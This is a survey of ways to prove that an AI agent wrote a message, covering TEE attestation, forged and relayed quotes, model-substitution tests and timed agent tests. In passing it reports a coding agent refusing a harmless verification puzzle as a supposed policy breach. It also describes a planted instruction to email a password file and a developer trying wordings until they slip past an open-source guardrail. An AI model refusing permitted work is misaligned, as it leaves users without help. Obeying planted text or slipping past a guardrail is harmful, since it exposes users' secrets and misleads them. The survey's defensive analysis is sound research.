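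Omega performs attestation in two stages, an approach Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. At first contact, the user sends a nonce and receives a quote for the platform, with the GPU's report attached. This happens only once because the platform doesn't change between tasks. After each task, Omega issues a shorter report with hashes of the user's input, the user's policy and the result. The report also includes stored hashes of the model, the data and the agent's own policy, plus a new nonce. The user can then tie each answer to a specific agent and model.

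Averaged over 100 runs, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and an agent 1.6 seconds. A first check of all three would take about 25 seconds if they ran one after another. Hashing the input and output added around 0.2 seconds per task, which is the main recurring delay once the system has stored the other results. Larger models take longer to hash, and frontier models are far larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in Bodea and colleagues' speed tests. Excluding measurement time, Omega's agents in those tests took 36 per cent longer per turn than agents in ordinary containers with no hardware protection, but were 5 to 20 per cent faster than agents in separate protected machines.

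Bodea and colleagues tested the policies by planting malicious instructions in an agent's context, such as an instruction to email a file of passwords to an outsider. Without a policy, 90 to 100 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the type. With a policy, no attacks succeeded, although blocking one type relied on the user refusing to confirm a suspicious transfer. The best model's rate of correct tool calls fell from 99 per cent on ordinary tasks to 81 per cent when it had both malicious text in its context and a policy in force.

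These results come from an incomplete prototype that did not yet use the hardware's privilege levels or the measured start-up on which the design depends. Bodea and colleagues estimated the overhead of the privilege levels from a separate test. They also used an automated tool, Tamarin, to prove that the attestation protocol gives the promised guarantees if the hardware's own attestation works. The proof covers the protocol's design, not the prototype's code. The threat model excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing or memory use.

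Omega's task is also easier because all the agents run on one machine. If the purchasing agent in the dealer's office hires a freight agent at another firm, which then calls a haulier's booking tool, three machines each produce a separate quote. Forough and colleagues found no TEE design that supports combining such quotes into evidence about the whole chain.

### How an attested agent can deliver a person's words

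Suppose the dealer's agent passes every check in the maker's policy. A clerk at the dealer types, "Send the maker this message, word for word." The model copies the clerk's message and the program sends it. The hardware, code, weights and prompt are as the maker expects, and the attestation quote is valid. The clerk's instruction isn't tampering, because a purchasing agent is supposed to take instructions from the dealer's staff.

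The clerk could also answer through a tool with a harmless name, such as "stock lookup", that displays each question on the clerk's screen and returns whatever the clerk types. Or the clerk could edit the agent's saved notes, which the model then reads as its own memories. Measuring the agent's program more carefully would not help in any of these cases, because the clerk's words reach the program as data.

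*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. Other developers allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise cryptocurrency tokens. The paper proposes a framework for proving that an output came from a declared agent, and defines an output as authentic if it appears in a valid run of that agent. This definition excludes messages that the operator forges. The clerk's message would still count as authentic, because the agent did run and produce that text.

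Omega's report includes a hash of the input, which could help the maker somewhat. If the dealer disclosed the input, the maker could check it against the hash and see the clerk's instruction. But the hash alone does not reveal the input, and a dealer with something to hide would keep the input private.

### Removing the operator's input

The most convincing arrangement is a published program that its operator has no way to send messages to. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an early example called TEE_HEE, an agent that had its own X account and could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. The project aimed to prove that no person was controlling the agent after the initial setup, mainly by giving the agent provably exclusive control of the account.

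Attesting the program is no use if the operator can also log in and post, so the program needs exclusive control of the account. It can change the account's password to one generated inside the TEE, which the operator doesn't know. It must also take over the recovery email address, or the operator could request a password reset. After that, the program chooses when to read, calls the model and posts the result. It offers no remote login, and the operator can't replace the program without detection because a new version has a new measurement.

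The measurement only confirms which program the server loaded, so a checker who relies on it has to read the source code or trust somebody who has. Whoever reads the code has to search for anything that would let a person supply text, including error-handling routines, configuration files and tools that fetch web pages from an address the operator controls. This is feasible for a small program with a few fixed inputs, but probably not for a general-purpose agent with a browser and dozens of tools.

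The developer still influences such an agent by writing its system prompt and choosing its model, its tools and the sources it reads. An instruction such as "praise this token whenever you can" would shape every post without dictating any of them. If the developer publishes these choices, readers can at least see them and discount the posts accordingly.

Inputs are harder to deal with. If the agent reads replies from the public, anyone can send it one, including the developer using another account. A reply may even contain a sentence for the agent to repeat. Publishing a log of the inputs next to the posts would let readers find such requests, but not identify who was behind the account that sent them.

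The host, meaning whoever runs the machine, can also control which outputs are seen. Grigor and colleagues assume that the host can delay outputs, suppress them or reveal only some of them, and they don't claim to prevent this. A host could start twenty copies of the agent and promote the one whose opinions it prefers. Forough and colleagues add rollback, in which the host restores an older snapshot of the agent. Unless the program has a defence against this, the host can keep restarting it from the same point until it makes the decision the host wants. A person would then have chosen which text the public saw, even though the model wrote every post.

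The host can also switch the machine off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tool access, and examines what would change if agents could pay for their own. An operator who funds an agent has some influence over its existence, but this is different from writing its messages.

Few products come close to this arrangement. Grigor and colleagues reviewed seven platforms that market "autonomous" agents. The operator controls execution on four of them, and none of the seven makes its agents fully independent of the host.

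### When the model runs on someone else's servers

Many agents are small programs that assemble prompts, send them to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and act on the replies. A quote from the dealer's server covers this program. It can show that the program is written to contact a particular provider and check the provider's certificate, but not which model the provider then uses. Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 this way in their experiments, and they leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust the provider.

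The direct solution is for the provider to run the model in a TEE too and send a quote with each reply. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of providers that secretly substitute one model for another, Cai, Shi and colleagues judged TEEs the most robust defence, though they only work if the provider adopts them.

Without the provider's help, the dealer can still prove that a reply came from the provider's servers. Grigor and colleagues do this with a notary, a second party to the encrypted connection. The dealer's machine and the notary each hold part of the secret needed to run the connection, so neither can run it alone, but only the dealer's machine can read the contents. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The dealer can later show the maker selected parts of the exchange, which the maker can check against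 the notary's signature.

This method works with existing services but slows them down. A direct request to OpenAI's GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds on average. With a notary, the first request took 3.3 seconds and the thirty-second took 7.3, because every request resends the whole conversation. Sending requests through a TEE that records them took 2.3 seconds, but the text is unencrypted inside the TEE, so its secrecy depends on that hardware. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attaches such proofs to each decision. It took 5.8 seconds per decision with a notary and 4.2 with the TEE.

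The maker would have to trust the notary not to collude with the dealer, and the provider to use the model it names. The current version also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a dealer could reuse an old one. The method protects privacy by letting the dealer hide its prompt, but this conflicts with the maker's purpose, because a hidden prompt might contain a clerk's message with an instruction to repeat it.

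In principle, a provider could prove mathematically that a particular model produced a reply, without using special hardware or revealing the weights. These proofs of inference are far too slow for language models. Grigor and colleagues report about 15 seconds per output for LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network with 61,000 parameters, and estimate that proofs of this type multiply the resources a computation needs by 100 to 10,000.

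### Testing which model is answering

The remaining option is to infer the model from the text it produces. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that charges for one model on every request but secretly sends, say, a tenth of the requests to a cheaper one. The tester has a copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how unlikely that model would be to produce each reply.

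A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token, *s*, is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high values. The model's own probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect at each position, *H*, and its variance, σ². Adding these up over a whole reply gives a score:

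*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

If the advertised model wrote the reply, *z* should usually be near zero. Suppose a reply has a total surprisal of 60, while the expected total under the model is 36, with a standard deviation of 6. Then *z* is (60 − 36) / 6 = 4, which suggests that something else wrote the reply.

Honest providers complicate this because they use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A high temperature makes every reply look more surprising. Mei and colleagues therefore choose the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes a shift that affects the whole batch, but replies from a substitute model still stand out individually. The test counts the replies with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce. In one set of tests,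 the limit was 5 replies out of 200.

API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 ordinary endpoints (services offering a model) that Mei and colleagues treated as honest. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests caught none in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues presented one of these in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), where they warned that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test questions and send those to the genuine model. API-TAIL uses ordinary-looking requests, and a set of 200 costs less than 16 US cents in fees.

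The test failed when the substitute was very similar to the advertised model. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7 per cent of cases with long replies, even when a quarter of the replies came from the substitute. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

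A more basic obstacle for the furniture maker is that a system prompt can trigger the test. One endpoint in the study added its own system prompt to every request, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. Practically every agent adds a system prompt, and the maker, who sees only the agent's messages, may not know what it says. The test would therefore probably flag an honest dealer. The dealer is in a better position to run the test because it buys the model's output directly and can send requests without a system prompt. It could then tell the maker the result, but the maker would have to trust the dealer's report.

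### Attesting that a safety filter ran

A counterpart may care less about which model an agent uses than about whether the agent behaves acceptably. Developers often advertise a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks harmful ones, but users can't see whether it is on. Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail system lets a developer prove that the guardrail is on.

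The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a published wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then loads a private agent, whose inputs and outputs all pass through the wrapper. For each reply, the hardware signs a quote containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply together. The user can therefore check that the reply went through that guardrail, while the developer keeps the agent secret.

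Jin and colleagues tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on the messaging service Telegram. They changed a line of the guardrail's code, altered random bytes in the quote and replaced the reply after the hardware had signed, and verification caught every attempt. Running in the TEE made the filter and the agent 25 to 38 per cent slower. Producing a quote took about a tenth of a second and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 US cents an hour, or roughly $140 a month. The smallest ordinary server that could run the agent cost about one cent an hour, or roughly $8 a month.

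Because the hardware doesn't measure the private agent, the quote can't show that there is an AI agent behind the filter. A program that forwarded each question to a person and returned the typed answer could run behind the same filter. The unmeasured agent may also be able to bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to add only prompts, not executable code.

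The guardrail itself makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of those used in the experiments, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a standard set of conversations, and 41 per cent of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. A malicious developer can also look for ways around the guardrail. It must be open source for users to verify it, so the developer can download a copy and try different wordings in private until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users with false advice, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

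## Forged and relayed attestation

The maker's checks on the dealer's server assume that only genuine TEE hardware can sign a quote and that the quote describes the machine at the other end of the connection. In autumn 2025, researchers used about $1,000 of equipment to forge quotes that Intel's verification software accepted. In 2026, others showed that several attestation products would accept a genuine quote from the wrong machine.

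### Forged quotes

A server's memory chips sit outside the processor, so a TEE encrypts whatever it stores there. Anyone who can open the machine can still record the encrypted traffic. In September 2025 researchers did this to servers with Intel's SGX, in an attack called WireTap, and recovered the key that signs quotes. The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025) put the cost of their equipment at about $1,000. A month later *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the attack to newer servers and to Intel's TDX. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap was specific to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, while the later attack affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6, which use DDR5.

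Both attacks need physical access to the server, but little money or time. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on the research forum ethresear.ch, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

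The encryption is weak because it is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeats, and Chuang and colleagues worked out the signing key from these. SGX on consumer chips had avoided the problem, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel wanted up to a terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption on current processors.

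Suppose the dealer's server has one of these Intel processors. A forged quote could pass all the maker's checks. The certificate chain ends at Intel's root key, because Intel certified the signing key before anyone stole it. The firmware check succeeds because the key came from a machine that Intel rates "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. The forger copies in the maker's nonce and can enter any measurement. According to the ethresear.ch review, a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements still verified as UpToDate. The maker would reject those measurements, but a forger could just as easily enter the hash of release 4.2, which anyone can compute.

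The forgery also undermines attestation of graphics chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's scheme uses the protected virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's quote, they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two applications with no TEE protection, one of them a chat interface to a language model. Users of such a chatbot would have had apparently valid proof that the operator couldn't read their conversations, even though it could.

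Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine on AMD's processors, but they don't report extracting the key the hardware uses to sign quotes. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it. The attack on AMD's chips therefore exposes the secrets of a program that has a genuine quote, which matters for relaying.

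Neither company plans a fix. Intel repeated in its notice that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigations. Both companies had already said their TEEs don't fully protect against someone with physical access. But many of their customers use TEEs so that nobody has to trust whoever runs the machine.

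### When the suspect owns the machine

How much this matters to the maker depends on where the dealer's agent runs. If it runs on a rented server in a large data centre, the dealer can't touch the hardware. An attacker would have to get a device past guards and biometric locks, install it in a live server and retrieve the data, which is hard to do without leaving traces or witnesses, according to the ethresear.ch review. If the server is in the dealer's own office, the dealer can work on it undisturbed and has the most to gain from a false quote.

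Many blockchain networks are exposed to this problem because they admit any server that presents a valid quote, regardless of its location or owner. The WireTap researchers used a forged quote to join the test network of one such blockchain, Secret Network, and received a secret seed intended only for genuine TEEs. They recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted members.

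A forum for autonomous agents would be vulnerable in the same way. Agents such as TEE_HEE offer a quote as proof that their operator cannot write their posts. But an operator who owns an affected server could sign a quote containing the published program's hash without ever running the program, then type the posts by hand. The quote would still pass readers' checks. The proof of autonomy is therefore only as strong as the evidence that someone other than the operator has possession of the machine.

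### Vouching for custody of the hardware

An ordinary quote doesn't contain that evidence. Google, for instance, publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines use. According to the ethresear.ch review, anyone can run this firmware on a suitable machine at home and get a TDX quote that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. The equivalent evidence from Amazon and Microsoft carries the company's signature. Google was reportedly working on a way to link quotes to its machines when the review appeared.

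Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a signature of this kind to any of the main TEEs. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears either in the quote or in the manufacturer's certificate that comes with it. An organisation that runs servers reads each processor's identifier, puts it in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own key. The verifier checks the quote in the usual way, then checks that the organisation has certified the processor it came from.

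A stolen attestation key doesn't defeat this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip that held it. If a forger extracts a key from a server at home, the forged quotes trace back to a chip that no cloud company has certified. The check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. An organisation can also revoke a certificate when it sells a server or discovers an intrusion, without waiting for the manufacturer. It still needs a way to get the certificates to verifiers, and Sakurai leaves that problem open.

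Intel has its own version for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The owner signs an identifier that changes when somebody resets the machine, so endorsements of the old identifier stop working. The ethresear.ch review criticised the lack of tools for this, but by September 2026 Intel was shipping them with its attestation software, according to Sakurai. AMD can give registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company, though Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.

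If the operator can't or won't sign, other people can inspect the server's location in person. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, launched a consortium called Proof of Cloud with several other TEE projects. Its members verify that each other's servers are in data centres that prevent physical access. Registering a machine requires costly measures, such as a visit by witnesses, and then a majority vote of the members, so this is unlikely to suit a dealer who wants to order chairs the same day.

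With an endorsement of custody, the maker can again infer from a valid quote that the program is running in a working TEE, provided that the endorsing organisation keeps intruders away from its servers and doesn't tamper with them itself. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach those servers. The maker also has to decide whose endorsements to accept. TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue certificates, including the dealer, but if the dealer certifies its own server, the maker still has to trust the dealer. A certificate from Amazon is stronger evidence because Amazon has no stake in the chairs.

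This brings back a gatekeeper, which open networks had used attestation to avoid. The ethresear.ch review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could run a server or had started to. Secret Network, for example, now automatically admits servers hosted on Microsoft's cloud, but other servers need a place on an approved list or a vote by the members. One reader asked whether the review's conclusion was just that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its author replied that the attacks work only when an attacker has the physical machine, and that keeping it with a cloud company prevents this. The author also conceded that this means trusting a few companies, and that a government with power over one of them remains a threat.

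The reader has a point about the cloud companies, since the ethresear.ch review says that Google could get into any TEE on its servers through the boot firmware it supplies. The summary also describes somebody who runs an agent at home and wants strangers to believe the quote, because that person can't get an endorsement from a large cloud company without moving to its servers. The review's author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs, and acknowledges that the criticisms apply to Ritual too. That job gives the author an interest in finding that open networks can recover, and the review does conclude that endorsements make them partly achievable now. It estimates that hardware that needs no endorsement is years away.

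### Relayed quotes

An attacker who can't forge a quote may be able to relay a genuine one. Suppose the maker's software tries to connect to the dealer's agent to arrange a delivery date, but an impostor has redirected the connection. The maker sends a nonce. The impostor forwards it to the dealer's real agent, receives a valid quote and passes it back. Every signature is genuine and the nonce is correct, but the quote describes a different machine from the one the maker is connected to.

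*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an impostor who reads each request, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer. Everything appears to work, so the requester may never notice. The impostor could also change the answers, in which case a person would be writing the messages while an AI agent elsewhere supplied the attestation.

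A dishonest counterpart can relay attestation without intercepting anyone's connection. *PRA-TLS* (2026) considers an attacker-controlled client application that passes the attestation request to another machine running the expected software. Someone posing as an attested agent could keep one genuine installation just to answer such requests, while writing the messages on an ordinary laptop, much as a person can relay a timed test to a model.

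To prevent relaying, the evidence must be valid only for the connection that carries the conversation. Most such connections use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange fresh public values and use them to compute the same secret. From this secret they derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server then proves its identity by signing the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate, and both sides derive more keys for the conversation. An impostor in the middle has a separate connection to each party, with different secrets. If the dealer's agent includes a value derived from its own connection's secrets in its quote, the quote won't match the maker's connection.

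### Before, during or after the handshake

Whether the quote can include such a value depends on when the hardware signs it. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, compare three times at which this can happen:

| When the hardware signs | What developers have to change | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate arrangements, and software that runs over TLS | Replay, diversion |
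| During the handshake | TLS itself, and software that runs over it | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | Only software that runs over TLS | None |

Evidence produced before the handshake can't contain anything specific to the connection, so an attacker may be able to replay it later. In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the connection to a different machine that runs identical software. If a fraudster also runs release 4.2 in a TEE, the maker could connect to the fraudster's copy and see the measurement it expected.

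Attesting during the handshake would let the maker know what software it was dealing with before sending any data. But the server's hardware signs the evidence before the server has finished proving its identity and before the keys for the conversation exist. For Sardar and colleagues, the core problem is that the evidence refers to a party that nobody has authenticated.

### Seven ways of binding, all open to relay

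The attested program can put any value in one field of a quote, and designers use this field to link the evidence to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet examined seven choices of value with ProVerif, a tool that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol and either finds attacks or proves that the model excludes them. They checked whether each value tied the evidence to the shared secret, to the handshake keys and to the conversation keys, each a stronger tie than the last. The results below come from an expanded account of the work, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues' *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026). The "early exporter" in the table is a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message.

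| Value in the quote | Where designers have used it | Strongest tie |
|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's private processing service for AI | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | No example given | None |
| The early exporter | No example given | Shared secret |
| The server's public key | No example given | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No example given | Shared secret |
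| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium | None |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An IETF draft that its authors have since withdrawn | Shared secret |

All seven are open to relay, because none ties the evidence to the keys that protect the conversation. The analysis includes a repair that ties it to the handshake keys, but still not to the conversation keys. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to do the latter without further assumptions. In a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list on 1 March, Sardar (2026) wrote that none of the bindings then under study achieved even the weakest tie. By July, Sardar (2026) reported in *Intra-handshake.fail* that the three bindings that use the early exporter did achieve it.

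Ordinary security reviews can miss this kind of flaw. The security firm Trail of Bits had thoroughly assessed Meta's system without finding the relay attack, and had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

What an attacker needs depends on the binding. If the quote contains only the client's nonce, as in Meta's design, the attack that Sardar and colleagues outline requires no stolen key, because the attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine agent. If the quote contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The maker checked the dealer's server in this second way, using a quote that included a hash of a key made inside the TEE. That check works as long as the private key stays inside the TEE.

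CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes a flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads confidentially. An attacker who extracts the private key can relay or divert the connection, because the attestation evidence is bound to the key but not to the TLS channel. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD's and Intel's TEEs and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

By 5 September 2026, Sardar and colleagues had counted eleven published entries for vulnerabilities in attestation during the handshake, with severity scores from 7.4 to 9.1. The count makes the problem look more widespread than the entries show, because three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI and five concern packages from a single company, Privasys. None is an advisory from Meta, although Sardar and colleagues list Meta's system as vulnerable. They also observe that CVE-2026-33697 scores higher than earlier published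 flaws in confidential computing. That comparison leaves out WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacks that forged quotes outright, which have no scores because the chip makers consider them out of scope.

### Attesting after the handshake, and the objections

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to exchange evidence only after the handshake, through the finished connection. Both sides can then compute a value from the connection's final secrets and include it in the quote. Privasys archived its earlier design and switched to this one in September 2026, a day after publishing its advisories. The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype had already been declared vulnerable and archived in July.

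The evidence for the new arrangement is less complete than the evidence against the old one. Sardar and colleagues say they know of no attacks on the new arrangement and believe it can tie attestation evidence to the conversation keys. Sardar is also an author of the IETF draft that proposes it, and so has an interest in the outcome. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the attacks on the old arrangement, because other IETF participants have reproduced them and several vendors have acknowledged them.

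Not everyone in the IETF has accepted this conclusion. At an early meeting, participants questioned Sardar's claim that attestation during the handshake was insecure, and the ProVerif work was partly a response. The September draft states that the published vulnerabilities don't depend on the model's allowance for weak cryptography, which seems to answer another objection. It also acknowledges that the analysis covers only connections in which the server is the attested party, and omits those that start from a key both sides already share. The dealer's agent would usually be the client when it places an order, so the formal results don't directly cover that case.

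Other designers have proposed attesting both during and after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later attestation may prevent relaying, but they know of no security property that the earlier one adds. An early check could let the maker refuse an unsuitable machine sooner, but the maker can get the same protection by sending nothing sensitive until the later check succeeds.

Sakurai disputes how easy a relay attack is. If the quote includes the server's public key, the attacker needs a private key that should never leave the TEE. Sakurai argues that only a physical attack could extract it, so an endorsement that the machine is in safe custody protects against relaying as well as forgery. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* similarly states that an attacker would need physical access or an advanced side-channel or processor attack.

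This argument works only if the software has no bugs that leak keys, and Sakurai explicitly sets such bugs aside. But Sardar and colleagues point out that a flaw in the agent's code could reveal the key, or that an operator could supply the key from outside and keep a copy. Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014, let attackers read private keys from web servers' memory over the internet. An agent that runs a browser and dozens of tools inside its TEE could have a similar bug in any of them. Custody endorsements also don't help when a quote contains only a nonce, and Sakurai recognises this by limiting the argument to stronger designs.

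Gu and colleagues' system, TLSLatch, takes a different approach, which suggests that timing alone doesn't decide the matter. The quote contains a hash of the fresh public value that the server sent for this handshake, and the client's machine holds back all data until it has verified the quote. Someone who has stolen the server's certificate key can still start a connection in its name, but lacks the private half of the fresh value and so can't read what the client sends. Gu and colleagues prove this on the assumption that the approved software generates the fresh value inside the TEE and never lets its private half out. Sardar's seven bindings don't include this one, which may be an example of the further assumptions that attestation during the handshake would need.

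The furniture maker has a practical reason to prefer attestation after the handshake, whichever side is right about relaying. It wants fresh evidence with each order, and the handshake may be long over by then, so it needs a way to request evidence over an open connection anyway. It can use the same method for the first check of the day. The maker should still ask who has custody of the server, because a forger with a stolen attestation key can sign a quote for any connection.

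## Timed tests that people fail and AI agents pass

Attestation needs special hardware, published code and somebody to vouch for the server's location. A forum for AI agents that admits strangers can't expect many of them to have all this. It can instead give each newcomer a timed test that an AI agent can finish within the limit and an unaided person cannot. This requires only an internet connection, and the forum judges the newcomer by its answers. A time limit alone doesn't stop scripts, so the task must also require a model.

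### Tests of pure computation

BOTCHA, an open-source tool from the company Dupe, keeps people out of services meant for agents. In its speed challenge, the server sends five numbers and the counterpart must return the SHA-256 hash of each within 500 milliseconds. A person can't compute the hashes by hand in that time, or even paste the numbers into a website that computes them. A script of a few lines can hash all five almost instantly. BOTCHA's library includes a function for this, so an agent passes by running the same code as a script would, without using its model to compute the answers.

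Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in several other open-source tests, in which the counterpart must, for example, list prime numbers or decode text from a standard format. A ten-line script can solve each of them, so a pass shows only that the counterpart is automated.

By default, BOTCHA adds three reasoning questions, such as logic puzzles and analogies, which are harder for a script to answer. But a counterpart can skip the puzzles and buy an access token for a tenth of a cent in cryptocurrency, so a website that accepts BOTCHA's tokens has to check how the holder got the token to know whether they took a test. Dupe acknowledges that BOTCHA doesn't block all automation, and says the speed challenge is meant to ensure that somebody had to write code. Dupe also accepts code for the project only from AI agents. The test for contributors is to compute five hashes in five minutes, which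 a person could probably do with a hashing website.

### Garbled word problems

browser-use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a task that needs some understanding of language. Secilmis, in *Prove You Are a Robot*, describes a test that agents could solve to get an API key. A program picks a type of maths problem, the numbers and a language at random. It spells the numbers in that language, then alternates capital and small letters, inserts symbols and breaks up words.

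In the published example, two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined 118 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116. The numbers are written in Toki Pona, an invented language in which "luka" means five. The trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird flies 116 × 100/118, or about 98.3 miles. A script would have to undo the garbling, recognise numbers in many languages and know which formula solves each problem.

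In *Prove you are a robot*, a Hacker News discussion of the test, lukasec explained that browser-use mainly wanted to stop scripts that collect API keys in bulk. It wanted to admit everyone's agents and didn't mind if a few people with tools got through. One reader nearly solved a problem by hand, with a little help from an agent, when the numbers were in Chinese characters. Another thought more than 100 million people could read such a text as a slightly jumbled maths problem.

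Some genuine agents had more trouble. One reader's Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused the task as an apparent breach of its usage policy, and another's Gemma 4 model looped endlessly. These are single reports, so they don't show how often agents failed. browser-use retired the test in August 2026 and now tells people to create an API key themselves and give it to their agent.

When Wiz examined Moltbook, the site had no way to check whether an account was run by a model. It has since added a simpler test of this kind. A new post stays hidden until the account solves a garbled arithmetic problem with two numbers and one operation, such as one about a lobster that swims at twenty metres and slows by five. The account has five minutes to solve the problem for a post and 30 seconds for a new forum. Moltbook says in its instructions that "only real AI agents with language understanding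 can pass".

Elyan Labs' *moltbook-verify* (2026), a program that follows fixed rules and contains no model, passed Moltbook's test about 70 per cent of the time across more than 120 comments. Elyan Labs also points out that anyone can read the garbled text in seconds, while small language models with around 3 billion parameters often can't. Moltbook suspends an account for days after ten failures. A script that fails 30 per cent of the time would reach that limit after about 33 attempts, but a genuine agent with a weak model could reach it sooner.

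### Three linked rounds of reading

Xu and colleagues' test, aCAPTCHA (short for Agent CAPTCHA), is meant to exclude people and scripts together. It tests action, reasoning and memory, the three abilities in their vector ⟨*x*, *r*, *s*⟩, under a time limit τ that lies well above an agent's time and well below a person's:

*T*(agent) ≪ τ ≪ *T*(person)

The task had to meet three conditions: research on human abilities gives a minimum time for it, no script can do it, and a program can generate it in quantity. Hashing fails the second condition. General-knowledge questions fail the first, because a person may already know the answer. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), which looks for puzzles that make agents use computing power, found further problems with the obvious candidates: a search engine can answer trivia, ordinary solver programs can handle puzzles made up of a list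 of constraints, and maths and logic puzzles are hard to generate at varying difficulty.

Xu and colleagues chose reading comprehension. A session has three rounds, each with its own time limit:

1. The server sends a technical report and a question about it. The counterpart reads the report, works out the answer and submits it in a web request.
2. The server sends a second report, which refers to the first only indirectly, for example as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The counterpart has to remember the first report to understand the second.
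3. The third report refers to findings from both earlier rounds.

The server rejects the counterpart at the first wrong or late answer. A program that can only return a model's text can't make the web requests, and a script can't understand the reports. A counterpart that forgets the first round should fail the second. The links between rounds also stop a counterpart from having separate helpers solve the three reports at the same time.

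Xu and colleagues publish a sample first round from biochemistry, in which a laboratory has flagged five enzymes for unusual readings. An early automated report singles out TYR_K3, but later trials did not repeat its readings. The correct answer is PFK1, whose deviation appeared in three separate assays. The report never singles out PFK1, so the counterpart has to compare the descriptions of all five enzymes. Answers have at most 20 characters, so the server can check them by comparing strings.

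### How long a person would need

Xu and colleagues estimate the minimum time for a person by adding the times for reading, deciding and typing:

*T*(person) ≥ *L*/5 + 0.35 + *A*/0.9

Here *L* is the length of the report in tokens and *A* is the length of the answer. A person reads about 5 tokens a second, needs at least 0.35 seconds to make a decision and types about 0.9 tokens a second. The average report has 682 tokens and the longest answer has 10, so the estimate for one round is 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1, or about 148 seconds. The same calculation for the shortest and longest reports gives:

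| Report | Tokens | Reading | Deciding | Typing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 352 | 70.4 s | 0.35 s | 11.1 s | 82 s |
| Average | 682 | 136.4 s | 0.35 s | 11.1 s | 148 s |
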